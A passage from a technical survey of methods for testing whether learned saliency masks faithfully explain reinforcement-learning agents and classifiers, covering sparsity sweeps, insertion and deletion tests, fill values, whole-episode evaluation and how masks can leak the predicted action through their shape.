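Part of that rise may come from how the insertion test works rather than from a better explanation. A nearly white mask gives the pixels almost equal values, so the test restores them in an almost arbitrary order. The mask then scores badly even though it correctly shows that the classifier received the whole image.

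The two classifiers were also trained differently. The insertion test starts from an image of pure noise, and Formby and colleagues fill the hidden parts of their masked images with the same kind of noise. There is almost no noise in the training images of a classifier trained behind white masks, whereas nearly every masked image contains it when the masks are sparse. The classifier trained behind sparse masks would therefore probably do better on half-restored images, whatever order the pixels were restored in. Restoring pixels in random order for both classifiers would show how much of the gain comes from the masks.

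With the same sparsity target, masking reduced accuracy by very different amounts across datasets. Accuracy on masked images was lower than an ordinary classifier's by 8.4 points on CIFAR-100, 2.2 points on ImageNet and 0.6 points on ultrasound scans, where the masks could hide black borders without losing useful information. A penalty that does little harm in one game may therefore remove essential information in another.

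### Does the last region to disappear matter most?

Shi and colleagues doubted that a mask's brightness could be verified as a measure of importance, so they ranked features by how long they stayed in the mask as α increased. In the driving simulator, the masks narrowed to the inner sides of the yellow centre line and the white edge line, and distant stretches of line disappeared before nearby ones. They concluded that the inner sides matter more to the agent than the outer sides, and nearby lines more than distant ones.

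Redundancy alone could produce the same order. The two sides of a painted line move together in the image, so an agent that sees one of them learns little from the other. Suppose that the policy's steering output is

z = 0.6·max(i, o) + 0.4·d

where i and o stand for the inner and outer sides of the edge line, d stands for the dashed centre line, and all three equal 1 in the current frame. With a squared error and an L1 penalty, the best mask hides one side of the edge line at any positive α, because that side adds nothing while the other is visible. Say it hides the outer side. The dashed line then fades out completely at α = 0.16, and the inner side lasts until α = 0.6.

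The policy treats the inner and outer sides identically, yet the sweep ranks the inner side as the most important feature and the outer side as the least important. In the full frame, hiding only the inner side would not change the output, whereas hiding only the dashed line would lower it by 40%.

To test for this, one can repeat the sweep with the inner side permanently masked out. In the example, the outer side then lasts until α = 0.6. If the same happened in the driving simulator, the original order would reflect an arbitrary choice between two equivalent cues. If the output error stayed high instead, the inner side would provide something that the outer side can't replace.

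The finding about distance is a little stronger. Distant lines cover few pixels, so keeping them adds little to the penalty, yet they disappeared first. On a straight road, though, they repeat what the nearby lines show. Frames just before a bend would be a fairer test, because there the distant lines contain information that the nearby ones lack.

Shi and colleagues also had the agent drive while seeing only masked frames, using masks trained at different values of α. The same policy earned its highest returns with masks that kept most of the lane markings and hid most of the background. The share of lane markings kept, multiplied by the share of background hidden, accounted for 50% to 76% of the variance in returns, depending on the map.

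When the mask is meant to explain the agent, it is better to choose the penalty strength α by how closely the agent's actions on the masked frames match those it would have taken on the full frames. Choosing the α that gives the highest return would be a mistake, because a mask that improves the driving has changed the agent's behaviour.

### When the penalty changes the policy

In the sweep by Horsch and colleagues, α is the target share of open paths, so a lower value means more sparsity. They trained new policies for each value and measured returns on unseen levels. Every degree of sparsity they tried improved returns in Dodgeball, but sparsity helped much less in Maze. A wide range of values worked well in most games, although Horsch and colleagues say they don't know how to find the best one efficiently.

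High returns don't show which α gives the most faithful attention mask, since a policy can play well without producing a mask at all. In Coinrun, an ordinary convolutional policy with no attention mask scored 8.92 on unseen levels, slightly more than the sparse policy's 8.84.

Each value of α produces different policies, so each mask has to be tested against its own policy, whereas a sweep over post-hoc masks compares them all with one fixed policy. One could alter the parts of the screen that have no open path to the output and record how often the action changes. A policy with every path open would pass automatically because there would be nothing to alter, so the result is only meaningful alongside the share of paths that remain open.

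Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, did measure the quality of explanations while changing the policy. They trained teams of three to five simulated robots that exchange messages, for example to avoid collisions that they can't see coming. Each robot uses attention weights a_j to combine the messages. An extra training term penalises the entropy of these weights,

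−Σ a_j log a_j

which is lowest when a robot attends to only one message. Kailas and colleagues then removed the links that an explanation marked as important, to test necessity, and kept only those links, to test sufficiency.

When Kailas and colleagues added the penalty, the attention weights became the best of the three explanation methods they compared in all three tasks, and the teams performed about as well as before. The other two methods usually improved on at least one measure. Some of this improvement follows directly from the penalty, since the paper proves that concentrating the weights widens the gap between the marked links and the rest. The policies also suit this kind of explanation unusually well. They have a single attention layer, and each message contains only what one robot observed, so a weight near zero limits that robot's influence.

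### Sparser attention in text models

Text classifiers usually mix information from different words before applying attention weights. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested the effect of sparsity in such models. They used a variant of sparsemax with an adjustable degree of sparsity, λ, and compared the attention weights with gradient-based importance scores. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and word importance fell as λ increased.

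In a small transformer trained on film reviews, switching from softmax to sparsemax made attention a more accurate guide to which internal states the classifier used, but a less accurate guide to which words had shaped those states. The correlation between attention and the importance of the states rose from 0.76 to 0.92, while the correlation with the importance of the words fell from 0.67 to 0.44.

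Meister and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume sparse attention is more interpretable without concrete evidence. Their results support that. They also suggest that sparsity may make matters worse, and here the evidence is mixed:

- They tested two kinds of network on three datasets. In four of the six combinations, sparsemax lowered the correlation between attention and the words' gradient scores. In the other two it rose, in one case from 0.25 to 0.45.
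- They suspect that sparsity causes each internal state to mix more words, but their own measure of mixing fell in five of the six combinations.
- They write that importance spreads over more words as sparsity increases. The correlations they report with λ are negative, which would mean the opposite, given that they define a larger λ as more sparsity.

Meister and colleagues acknowledge that gradient scores aren't a ground truth for what a classifier uses either. They also mention a contrary result by Treviso and Martins, whose word-selection explanations worked better with sparse attention. A survey, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), reports that sparsity decreased "plausibility" in Meister and colleagues' experiments. The term is easy to misread, because no people judged the explanations.

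In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) avoided gradient scores by building tasks in which the relevant part of the input is known. Each input is a mosaic of segments, only one of which determines the label. One trained model classified mosaics with 100% accuracy but gave its highest attention score to the right segment only about 67% of the time. For one of the three classes, it had learned to attend to the background instead of the relevant segment, and it recognised the class from that. Training methods that encourage sparsity improved focus on the relevant segment.

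The model that Pandey and colleagues used scores each segment separately, before information from different segments is combined. The robots' messages were also unmixed, but in Meister and colleagues' classifiers, the representation of each word already included information from other words. This suggests that sparsity helps when each item that receives attention contains only one part of the input. None of these studies was designed to test that idea, but if it is right, a sparsity penalty should help more with a mask on raw pixels, or on a list of separate objects, than with attention over a grid of convolutional features.

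More recent work on sparse attention makes a different claim. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tune language models so that most attention links close, using on-off gates like those in sparse masked attention. They minimise the expected number of open links while holding the prediction loss at a chosen level:

minimise Σ_l E|A_l| subject to loss ≤ τ

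where A_l contains the gates in layer l, and τ is the highest loss they accept. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and the larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, while their losses rose by only about 0.02 and 0.04.

Draye and colleagues then searched for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. On a task that requires copying a letter, 9 attention heads were enough to explain 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model. Across several tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than those of the original models.

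This doesn't contradict Meister and colleagues, because it concerns which parts of the network produce an answer, not whether attention weights identify the important words. Draye and colleagues also tested those parts directly, by replacing their activity and measuring how the answer changed. However, the circuits belong to the fine-tuned model, which predicts text almost as well as the original but may do so in a different way. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists the need for fine-tuning as the method's main limitation. This limitation matters to someone who has to explain an existing agent, because they can't simply replace it with a sparser one.

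### How to run a sweep

A sweep over penalty strengths for a post-hoc mask should start with a frame that contains only the fill value. If a Mario agent runs right in 60% of frames, and also runs right when given a blank frame, an empty mask already has 60% agreement with the agent's original actions. The scores of all other masks need to be compared with this baseline.

The next step is to choose about eight penalty weights, each two or three times the previous one, and to train five mask generators at each weight from different random seeds. The weakest penalty should leave most of the frame visible, and the strongest should leave almost nothing. The policy, fill value, training frames and generator design should stay the same throughout. Zuo and colleagues trained for ten epochs on Mario in about 40 minutes, and at that rate all forty generators would take a little over a day.

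Each generator can be evaluated by running the policy on masked frames from episodes held out from the generator's training and recording the kept area, the action agreement and the output error. The output error can be the squared difference or the KL divergence between the policy's outputs on the full and masked frames. Action agreement isn't enough on its own, because it stays the same when the probability of the chosen action falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and a tiny disturbance can change it when two actions were nearly tied.

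Dim pixels still reach the policy, so every mask is worth rounding to black and white and measuring again. If the rounded mask does much worse, the policy was probably using the dim pixels.

The next step is to plot agreement and output error against the kept area, with one dot per generator. Area is a better axis than penalty weight because the weight's meaning depends on the loss function. If the error stays low until the mask shrinks to 5% of the frame and then climbs steeply, a small region is enough for most decisions. If the error instead climbs steadily from the start, the policy uses much of the frame, and any small mask leaves out something it uses. The scatter among generators with the same penalty weight shows how large a difference between two settings must be to be meaningful.

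An average can also hide rare but important failures. A driving mask might be accurate on thousands of straight stretches of road and wrong in the ten frames before a crash. It therefore helps to plot separate curves for different situations, or for the worst 5% of frames.

Researchers should report the whole curve and label every mask image with its penalty weight, area and error. If there is room for only one mask, they should set the error tolerance before looking at any pictures, because choosing the mask that looks best would select for plausibility. They should then choose the smallest mask within that tolerance on validation frames and report its scores on separate test frames. Draye and colleagues adjust the penalty weight automatically during training to target a given tolerance, but drawing a curve this way still requires several tolerances.

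The next step is to compare the masks frame by frame and count how many of the five generators keep each region at each penalty weight. A region is worth flagging if some generators keep it and others drop it, or if it disappears at one weight and returns at a higher one. If generators that keep different regions all have low output errors, the regions are probably interchangeable. If the output error is high only for the generators that dropped a region, their training probably failed.

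Even a region that all the generators keep could have a substitute. To show that such a region is indispensable, one would have to mask it out permanently and train again, as with the lane markings.

An empty area in a mask should be labelled "not needed at this penalty". The policy might still use the area, either a little in every frame or heavily when another cue is missing. An area that stays dark even at the weakest penalty is more likely to be one the policy ignores. But in the steering example, the outer side of the line is dark at every positive penalty, and the policy would still steer by it if the inner side were hidden.

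## Testing a mask by hiding and restoring pixels

Researchers usually test whether a finished mask is faithful by hiding part of the frame, running the policy again and checking whether its action changes. Such tests are still uncommon for reinforcement-learning agents. Beylier and colleagues note that researchers in the field have used saliency maps mainly for exploratory analysis, with little systematic measurement. The tests are simple to run, but different tests support different claims, and a mask can pass them for the wrong reasons.

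### Keeping or removing the marked region

Action agreement tests whether the marked region is sufficient. Take N frames from episodes that the mask generator never trained on, and record the policy's most probable action for each full frame s. Then replace everything outside the mask m with the fill value to get the masked frame s′, and count how often the action stays the same:

agreement = (1/N) Σ [π(s′) = π(s)]

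The bracket is 1 when the actions match and 0 when they don't.

The complement test swaps m and 1−m, so the policy receives everything except the marked region. If agreement falls to about the level obtained with a blank frame, this supports the claim that the region is necessary. If it falls only to 80%, the rest of the frame was enough to produce the same action in four frames out of five.

Studies of classifiers often measure how much the probability of the original output drops, instead of counting matches. The drop should be small when only the region is visible and large when only the region is hidden. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that these two measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

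This can easily happen in Pong. Suppose the policy's probability of moving up is

p = 0.2 + 0.4·max(b, e) + 0.3·a

where b stands for the ball, e for the opponent's paddle and a for the agent's own paddle, each 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. On the full frame, p is 0.9. With only the ball visible it is 0.6, and with only the agent's paddle visible it is 0.5, so the ball makes the better mask if the claim is sufficiency. But hiding the ball leaves p at 0.9, because the opponent's paddle can replace it, while hiding the agent's paddle lowers p to 0.6. If the claim is necessity, the agent's paddle makes the better mask.

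More careful measurement wouldn't resolve this disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a highlighted region has no fixed meaning, so researchers have to decide what claim it represents before choosing a test.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Action agreement tests a mask as it stands, whereas insertion and deletion curves test how it ranks the pixels. An insertion curve tracks the probability of the originally chosen action as pixels are restored to a frame that contains only the fill value, from the highest mask value to the lowest. A deletion curve tracks the same probability as pixels are removed from the full frame in the same order. The score is the area under the curve, which should be high for insertion and low for deletion.

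We can use the Pong policy above as a small example by adding a fourth region, the score display, which this policy ignores. For simplicity, each step restores or removes a whole region.

| Order of the regions | Probability of "up" during insertion | Area | Probability of "up" during deletion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, own paddle, opponent's paddle, score | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.56 |
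| Own paddle, ball, opponent's paddle, score | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Average over all possible orders | 0.2, 0.48, 0.68, 0.83, 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.9, 0.83, 0.68, 0.48, 0.2 | 0.63 |

Each area is the average height of its curve. For the first insertion curve, the heights halfway through the four steps are 0.4, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.74. Putting the ball first gives the better insertion score, but putting the agent's paddle first gives the better deletion score. Even a random order scores 0.63 on insertion, so an insertion score is hard to interpret on its own.

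Insertion tests whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient, and deletion tests whether they are necessary. Both scores average over pixel sets of every size, from none to the whole frame, and most of those sets are larger than the mask that people look at. *What Pixels Are Enough?*, a study of image classifiers, also measures sufficiency when only the top 10% or 20% of pixels are visible, which is closer to what a mask image shows.

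The tests' names can also mislead. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), the deletion test removes the least important pixels first, so a higher score is better and is evidence that the remaining pixels are sufficient. When a mask is nearly black and white, thousands of pixels have the same value, and the score depends on how the code orders them. LIME scores whole regions, so when Huber and colleagues tested it, they restored the pixels within each region in random order.

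Both curves use only the order of the pixels, so they can't show that an object twice as bright in the mask matters twice as much. To test this, one can hide many random sets of pixels and correlate the sum of each set's mask values with the drop in the action's probability. Shanklin and colleagues list this test as faithfulness correlation.

### Controls

A random mask of equal area helps separate the effect of how much of the image is hidden from the effect of which part is hidden. *See like a Robot* (2026) uses this control with a policy that moves a robot arm based on images in which each pixel stores a position in space. Hiding the target object and the robot lowered the policy's success rate. The policy still succeeded in 51.5% of attempts when the same mask covered an irrelevant place, and in 52.5% when the same number of hidden pixels were scattered at random.

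The two versions gave similar results here, but scattered pixels can be too easy a control in a complement test. Removing every tenth pixel leaves most objects recognisable, so almost any compact mask will do more damage. A shifted copy of the mask is a harder control because it can hide whole objects.

Applying a mask from another frame tests whether the mask depends on the current situation. The other frame should come from a different episode, preferably at a moment when the agent chose a different action. If agreement stays as high with the other frame's mask, the generator may have learned only to keep the part of the screen where most things happen.

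The most demanding control is a plain object detector that uses no information about the policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) detected the moving objects in Atari games, hid everything outside the boxes around them, and trained new agents on the masked frames. In Ms. Pac-Man, these agents scored 5,880 points, compared with 3,174 for agents trained on ordinary frames, even though the masks removed the maze.

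In many games, then, the objects alone contain enough information to play well. A learned mask that outlines every object could therefore preserve an agent's actions without reflecting anything specific to that agent. To show that training against the policy improved the mask, it should outperform the detector's mask at the same area, or match it with a smaller area.

### VisionMask and five other methods

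Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods, but not with any of these controls. Three of the methods were Explainer, LIME and the patch-blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The other two were RISE, which averages the policy's response over many random masks, and SARFA, which scores patches by how specifically they affect the chosen action. The table shows two of the six environments, with all scores in percent.

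| Method | Mario: agreement | Mario: insertion | Mario: deletion | Highway: agreement | Highway: insertion | Highway: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 67.6 | 20.4 | 98.1 | 25.8 | 19.8 |
| Explainer | 92.2 | 49.0 | 23.6 | 95.0 | 24.4 | 20.4 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 38.0 | 18.9 | 82.5 | 22.1 | 20.0 |
| LIME | 78.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 | 77.8 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 21.4 | 55.6 | 97.6 | 25.6 | 20.4 |
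| Greydanus | 16.9 | 20.2 | 56.4 | 92.7 | 24.7 | 20.9 |

VisionMask had the highest agreement and insertion scores in all six environments. It had the lowest deletion score in all but Mario, where RISE did better. Its lead varies a lot. In Mario, its insertion score is almost 19 points above Explainer's. In the highway simulator, the insertion scores of all six methods are within 4 points of each other, and VisionMask's lead over SARFA in agreement is about ten of the 1,993 test frames.

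RISE's maps for Mario had a sparseness of only 2 out of 100, so they were almost uniformly grey and a person could hardly have read anything from them. They still had the best deletion score, because faint differences in brightness are enough to rank the pixels well.

The patch-based methods' agreement scores differ strangely between the two environments. In Mario, both methods preserved the action in exactly 16.9% of frames, not much more than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. In the highway simulator, they preserved it in 92.7% and 97.6%. Perhaps their maps, when used as masks, left the frame almost blank, and the policy always responded to blank frames with the same action. That action could be rare in Mario and very common on a highway. Measuring agreement on blank frames would help test this explanation, but Zuo and colleagues don't report it.

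VisionMask has a further advantage on this test because its training loss measures almost the same thing. Training raises the probability of the chosen action on the masked frame, and the test checks whether that action is still the most probable one. Both use the same policy, masking formula and background fill. Testing on held-out frames shows that the generator didn't just memorise its training frames, but the comparison is still unfair to methods that weren't trained for this purpose. Explainer, the only other method in the comparison with a trained generator, comes closest to VisionMask in Mario, which fits this explanation.

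Huber and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared perturbation maps for Atari agents. They left out the deletion test because it was too close to how these methods produce their maps. For a learned mask, high agreement mainly confirms that training worked. Agreement is still worth reporting, because a mask with low agreement isn't sufficient even under its own fill value.

A fairer comparison would reduce every method's map to the same number of fully visible pixels, such as the top 10%, and hide the rest with a fill value that none of the methods used. Each method should also be tuned thoroughly. Huber and colleagues, for example, tried 4,918 combinations of settings before their final comparison. Reporting agreement on the complement would also help. Zuo and colleagues train VisionMask to make the complement uninformative, but their closest test of this is the deletion score.

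### Frames the policy has never seen

All these tests run the policy on frames that the game would never produce, so the agent may change its action just because the frame looks strange. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes this as a fundamental limitation of such tests for image classifiers and reports that an obviously wrong map, called Fake-CAM, outscored leading methods on existing metrics. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the results depend on the size of the hidden pieces, what replaces them and which class's confidence is measured.

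Zuo and colleagues compared four fill values for VisionMask in Mario, including the average colour of the dataset ("mean") and a blurred copy of the frame ("blur").

| Fill value | Agreement (%) | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.8 | 67.5 | 20.4 | 47.1 |
| Black | 95.9 | 51.7 | 16.8 | 34.9 |
| Mean | 97.6 | 54.5 | 18.2 | 36.3 |
| Blur | 94.4 | 56.9 | 25.0 | 31.9 |

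Black gave the best deletion score, and background gave the best insertion score. Zuo and colleagues chose the background because its performance is more balanced. Both rows should describe the same setting, but agreement is 97.8% here and 95.9% in their main comparison, so small differences in the table may be noise.

The low deletion score for black may not mean that the masks were better. Black lowered both the deletion and insertion scores compared with the background, as would happen if black patches made the policy less likely to choose its original action wherever they were. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as Schinagl and colleagues do for image classifiers, cancels a shift that affects both curves equally, and black no longer comes first by that measure.

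The fill value appears in both VisionMask's training and the test formulas. If Zuo and colleagues changed both together, the rows are hard to compare, because each describes a different mask under a different test. Training one generator per fill value and testing each with all four would give sixteen results and show whether a generator still does well when the test uses a fill it never trained with.

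Results from Huber and colleagues suggest that a method's insertion score may depend on how the test fills the hidden pixels. They tested five perturbation methods on four Atari agents, using 1,000 frames per game and restoring 84 pixels at a time, or about 1.2% of the frame. In Frostbite, the method that covers patches with black had an average insertion score of 5.65 when the test also used black, while random maps scored 0.51. When the test filled the hidden pixels with random values, the method scored 0.56 and random maps scored 0.88. Changing the patches from black to grey raised the method's score under random fill to 3.54, but its scores under black fill dropped to about the random level. Blurring, which people often choose because it seems neutral, also did well with only one of the two fills.

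These scores measure the agent's estimate of the return. Huber and colleagues also measured the advantage, which is the value of the chosen action relative to that of the situation. In Pac-Man with black fill, covering patches scored better on the estimated return (3.08 against SARFA's 0.83), while SARFA scored better on the advantage (1.7 against 1.23). The advantage is the right quantity for explaining an action. None of the SARFA maps they examined marked the game's score display, which is a good indicator of the situation's value.

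A realistic fill value can also cause problems. For Seaquest, Zuo and colleagues fill hidden areas with the empty sea and the background of the oxygen bar. Hiding the oxygen bar presumably makes the tank look empty, so the test shows how the agent acts when it is out of air rather than when it can't tell how much is left.

Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, who study classifiers, consider the fill value a common weak point of learned masks. They recommend sampling several fills that fit the visible part of the image and averaging the model's outputs:

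π̄ = (1/K) Σₖ π(m⊙s + (1−m)⊙rₖ)

where r₁ to r_K are the sampled fills. On datasets where they knew which features mattered, this led to more reasonable selections than a single constant fill. For an agent, the samples might come from other frames of the game, but pasting in parts of another Pong frame could add a second ball. A generative model would avoid that, though it may also redraw the hidden object from clues around it, as it did with the smiles. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses a simpler option, which fills each gap by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding noise.

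One can also disturb the unmarked area without hiding it. Zhang and colleagues add random noise only to the parts of a robot's camera image they have labelled non-essential, leaving the relevant objects intact. Adding noise outside a learned mask would test whether the policy ignores changes there. That is a weaker claim than saying the marked region is sufficient, because an object outside it may still be recognisable under the noise.

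No fill value is neutral, so it makes sense to report each test with several fill values and keep the results separate. Schinagl and colleagues average their scores over black, mean and blurred fills. This is convenient for ranking methods, but the average can hide the fact that a map works with only one of the fills.

### Playing whole episodes with the mask

A test on recorded frames can't show how changed actions affect the rest of an episode. Shi and colleagues ran their driving agent through whole episodes, and on nine of ten maps it earned more reward with SSINet's masked frames than with full frames. They took this as a sign that the masks keep what matters for the task, but it is also evidence that the masks changed how the agent drove.

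If masked and unmasked driving were equally good and each map were a fair coin toss, the masked agent would win on nine or more maps only about 1% of the time. A standard identity in reinforcement learning links the difference in expected return, G, to individual actions:

G_masked − G_original = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The average is over episodes that the masked agent plays. A(s, a) is the original policy's advantage, which is how much return it would gain or lose by taking action a in state s and then continuing as usual. If the masked agent chose its actions with the same probabilities as the original in every state, these advantages would average zero and the returns would be equal. A higher return therefore means that the masked agent acts differently in at least some of the states it visits. Equal returns wouldn't prove that the two agents behave the same way, because good and bad changes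 can cancel out.

Shi and colleagues also report that the masked agent chose almost the same actions as the original on recorded sequences. This is compatible with the different returns, because small differences in action compound. A slightly different steering angle shifts the car's position, which changes the next frame. After a few seconds, the masked agent may be in situations that the original never reached and that neither the policy nor the mask generator was trained on.

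Suppose a driving agent earns one point per step for 100 steps, and its masked copy makes a wrong move in 1% of steps. If each wrong move loses only that step's point, the masked agent loses one point on average. If the first wrong move sends the car off the road and ends the episode, it loses about 37 on average. At VisionMask's 95.9% agreement in Mario, there would be about an even chance of at least one disagreement within 17 steps if disagreements were independent, though not every disagreement is a mistake.

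*Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated robot arm in which the two kinds of test gave very different results. A policy that received no information about the arm's position followed recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy, with errors 0.93 to 1.03 times as large, but it failed when it controlled the arm. The researchers then restarted the simulator from snapshots of these failed attempts. The full policy completed the task from 94.4% of the snapshots taken just before the grasp and 91.7% of those taken during it, compared with 5.6% for the policy without the arm's position. That input had looked unnecessary on recorded frames because the camera images usually showed where the arm was.

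For a mask, the remedy is to measure agreement in the states that the masked agent visits. At every step, the original policy receives the full frame and the masked agent receives the masked frame. The masked agent's action is sent to the game, while the original policy's action is only logged. The share of matching actions can then be compared with the share on recorded frames. If the policy has a memory, the test needs two copies of that memory, one built up from full frames and the other from masked frames.

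Much lower agreement in these episodes means the mask stops working once the agent leaves familiar situations. One can then add the new frames and the original policy's actions to the training data and retrain the generator. To find out whether a disagreement matters, one can save the game at that moment and let each of the two agents play on from there.

Researchers can also test necessity over whole episodes. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid objects from robot policies trained on demonstrations rather than rewards. Replacing the target object with background lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of 76 percentage points. For OpenVLA, hiding the object lowered success by 48 points, and hiding the robot's own body lowered it by 69. A mask that showed only the object would therefore have left out the robot's body, which OpenVLA depends on even more.

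Hiding the background also lowered the average success of every policy they tested. They conclude that the policies use the layout of the scene. This is plausible, but the background fills much of the picture, so success could also have fallen because hiding it produces a very unusual frame. Hiding object-sized patches of background, as in *See like a Robot*, would help to separate the two explanations.

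## Checking whether the mask leaks the action or ignores the policy

A mask can preserve the agent's action for a reason unrelated to the pixels it shows. The mask generator receives the whole frame, so it can infer the action and encode it in the mask's shape. In the opposite failure, the mask outlines the same objects whatever the policy does. Tests that hide and restore pixels can miss both failures, so each needs its own checks.

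### How a shape can spell out the action

Suppose a mask generator and the network behind it train together on Atari frames of 84 by 84 pixels. The generator works out that the agent should fire, and keeps only the second pixel of the top row. For "up" it keeps the third pixel, for "right" the fourth, and so on. The network behind the mask learns this list and picks the right action every time, although the kept pixel shows only background. (The background must differ from the fill value, or the network couldn't tell which pixel the generator had kept.)

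A frame has 7,056 pixels, so the position of a single kept pixel can carry log₂ 7056 ≈ 12.8 bits. Identifying one of the 18 possible Atari actions takes log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits. Dividing the positions equally among the actions gives 392 each, enough to also encode the generator's confidence.

Training can produce this code without anyone designing it. If the network that receives the masked input picks up a weak link between the mask's position and the action, training strengthens that link in both networks because they share a loss. The sparsity penalty then removes the other pixels, which have become redundant.

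Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that this is the best solution for a common way of training classifiers with masks. A mask generator chooses which features to keep, and a predictor guesses the label y from the masked input x_m. Together they maximise

E[ log q(y | x_m) − λR(m) ]

where q is the predictor's probability and R grows with the number of features kept. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal mask keeps at most one feature. Without the penalty, showing the whole input would do equally well. With it, the code beats every honest mask that needs two features or more.

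Their other construction is harder to spot because the mask shows features that do matter. A Seaquest agent might choose its action based on the submarine's position when oxygen is low, and on the nearest enemy's position otherwise. A mask generator can show only the submarine in the first case and only the enemy in the second. The choice of object then reveals which rule applies, so adding the oxygen bar would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. Someone looking at these masks would conclude that the agent ignores its oxygen, even though the oxygen level determines which rule it follows. Jethani and colleagues prove that the penalty favours leaving out such branching features whenever each branch uses a different set of inputs.

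### A predictor that can't learn the code

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, stops the predictor from adapting to the mask generator. The predictor trains on inputs in which each feature had a 50% chance of being removed. These random masks contain no information about the label, so the predictor learns only what the visible values imply. REAL-X then uses this predictor to train the mask generator. EVAL-X uses the same kind of predictor to test masks from any method.

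They compared REAL-X with two jointly trained methods, L2X and INVASE, and with BASE-X, a control that copies REAL-X's optimisation but trains both networks jointly. The table shows the results for handwritten digits. A classifier that sees the full image gets 97.8% of them right.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, keeping one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
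| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The predictor that had learned L2X's code was 96% accurate when given the single pixel L2X selected, while a predictor that hadn't learned the code did about as well as guessing. BASE-X encoded the digits 1 and 7 by keeping a few pixels or none.

For the branching problem, they used artificial data with eleven inputs, in which the sign of the last input decides which of the others determine the label. REAL-X selected that input every time on all three datasets, while the other methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. On the first dataset, INVASE predicted better than REAL-X when each method used its own predictor (0.803 against 0.782, where 0.5 is chance), but worse under EVAL-X (0.740 against 0.774). Comparing the methods by their own predictors would therefore have favoured INVASE, the one that leaked.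 However, irrelevant inputs made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, against 1.3% of INVASE's.

Copying EVAL-X for an agent means training a separate network to predict the policy's recorded actions from randomly masked frames. The 50% masking rate would be a poor choice here because it leaves far more visible than a typical agent mask, which might keep 5% of the frame. With a 784-pixel digit image, for example, about 400 pixels are nearly always visible during training. Even a faithful mask could then score badly, because the predictor wasn't trained on frames with so little visible. It would be better to vary the share of the frame that stays visible and to hide whole patches instead of scattered pixels.

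### Leakage that these tests miss

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define a mask as leaking if knowing that the generator chose to show exactly those features changes the probability of the label, even when the visible values are already known.

Their example has three random bits a, b and c. If c is 1, the label equals a with 90% probability, and if c is 0, it equals b with 90% probability. The mask shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c. Someone who sees only the value of a can guess the label with 70% accuracy, because a predicts it with 90% accuracy half of the time and 50% accuracy the other half. Someone who also knows that the generator selected a can infer that c is 1 and reach 90% accuracy, so the extra 20 percentage points come from knowing which bit was selected.

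This mask passes a complement test perfectly, because hiding the bit it shows always removes the one that mattered, and what remains doesn't help predict the label. VisionMask's entropy term rewards the same outcome, so it doesn't prevent this kind of leakage.

EVAL-X does better, but it can still rank a leaking mask first when mask size is limited, as it is for nearly all masks for agents. Puli and colleagues prove that a mask with the best possible EVAL-X score doesn't leak, but in this example no mask that shows only one bit can reach that score. The leaking mask gets an average log-probability of −0.44, while the masks that always show a or always show c, which don't leak, get −0.61 and −0.69. Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, builds on a direct measure of how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond what the features' values reveal. It ranks every mask that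 doesn't leak above every mask that does.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately exploited the gap. One of its methods obtains the classifier's prediction for a film review, then selects words that usually go with that label, whatever role they played in this review. With ten words per review, EVAL-X's predictor was right 83.7% of the time, too often for the test to flag the words as encoded. A predictor trained on random masks responds to these words because they carry evidence for the label. But the method chose them based on a prediction that the rest of the review had determined.

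### Choosing what to show without looking

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, derived the exact condition under which a mask generator doesn't leak. If two frames s and s′ look identical through a mask m, the generator must be equally likely to choose m for both:

P(m | s) = P(m | s′) whenever m⊙s = m⊙s′

One way to test for leakage is to change something outside the mask in a frame and run the generator again. If the mask changes, its shape depends on something it hides, and that single pair of frames proves leakage.

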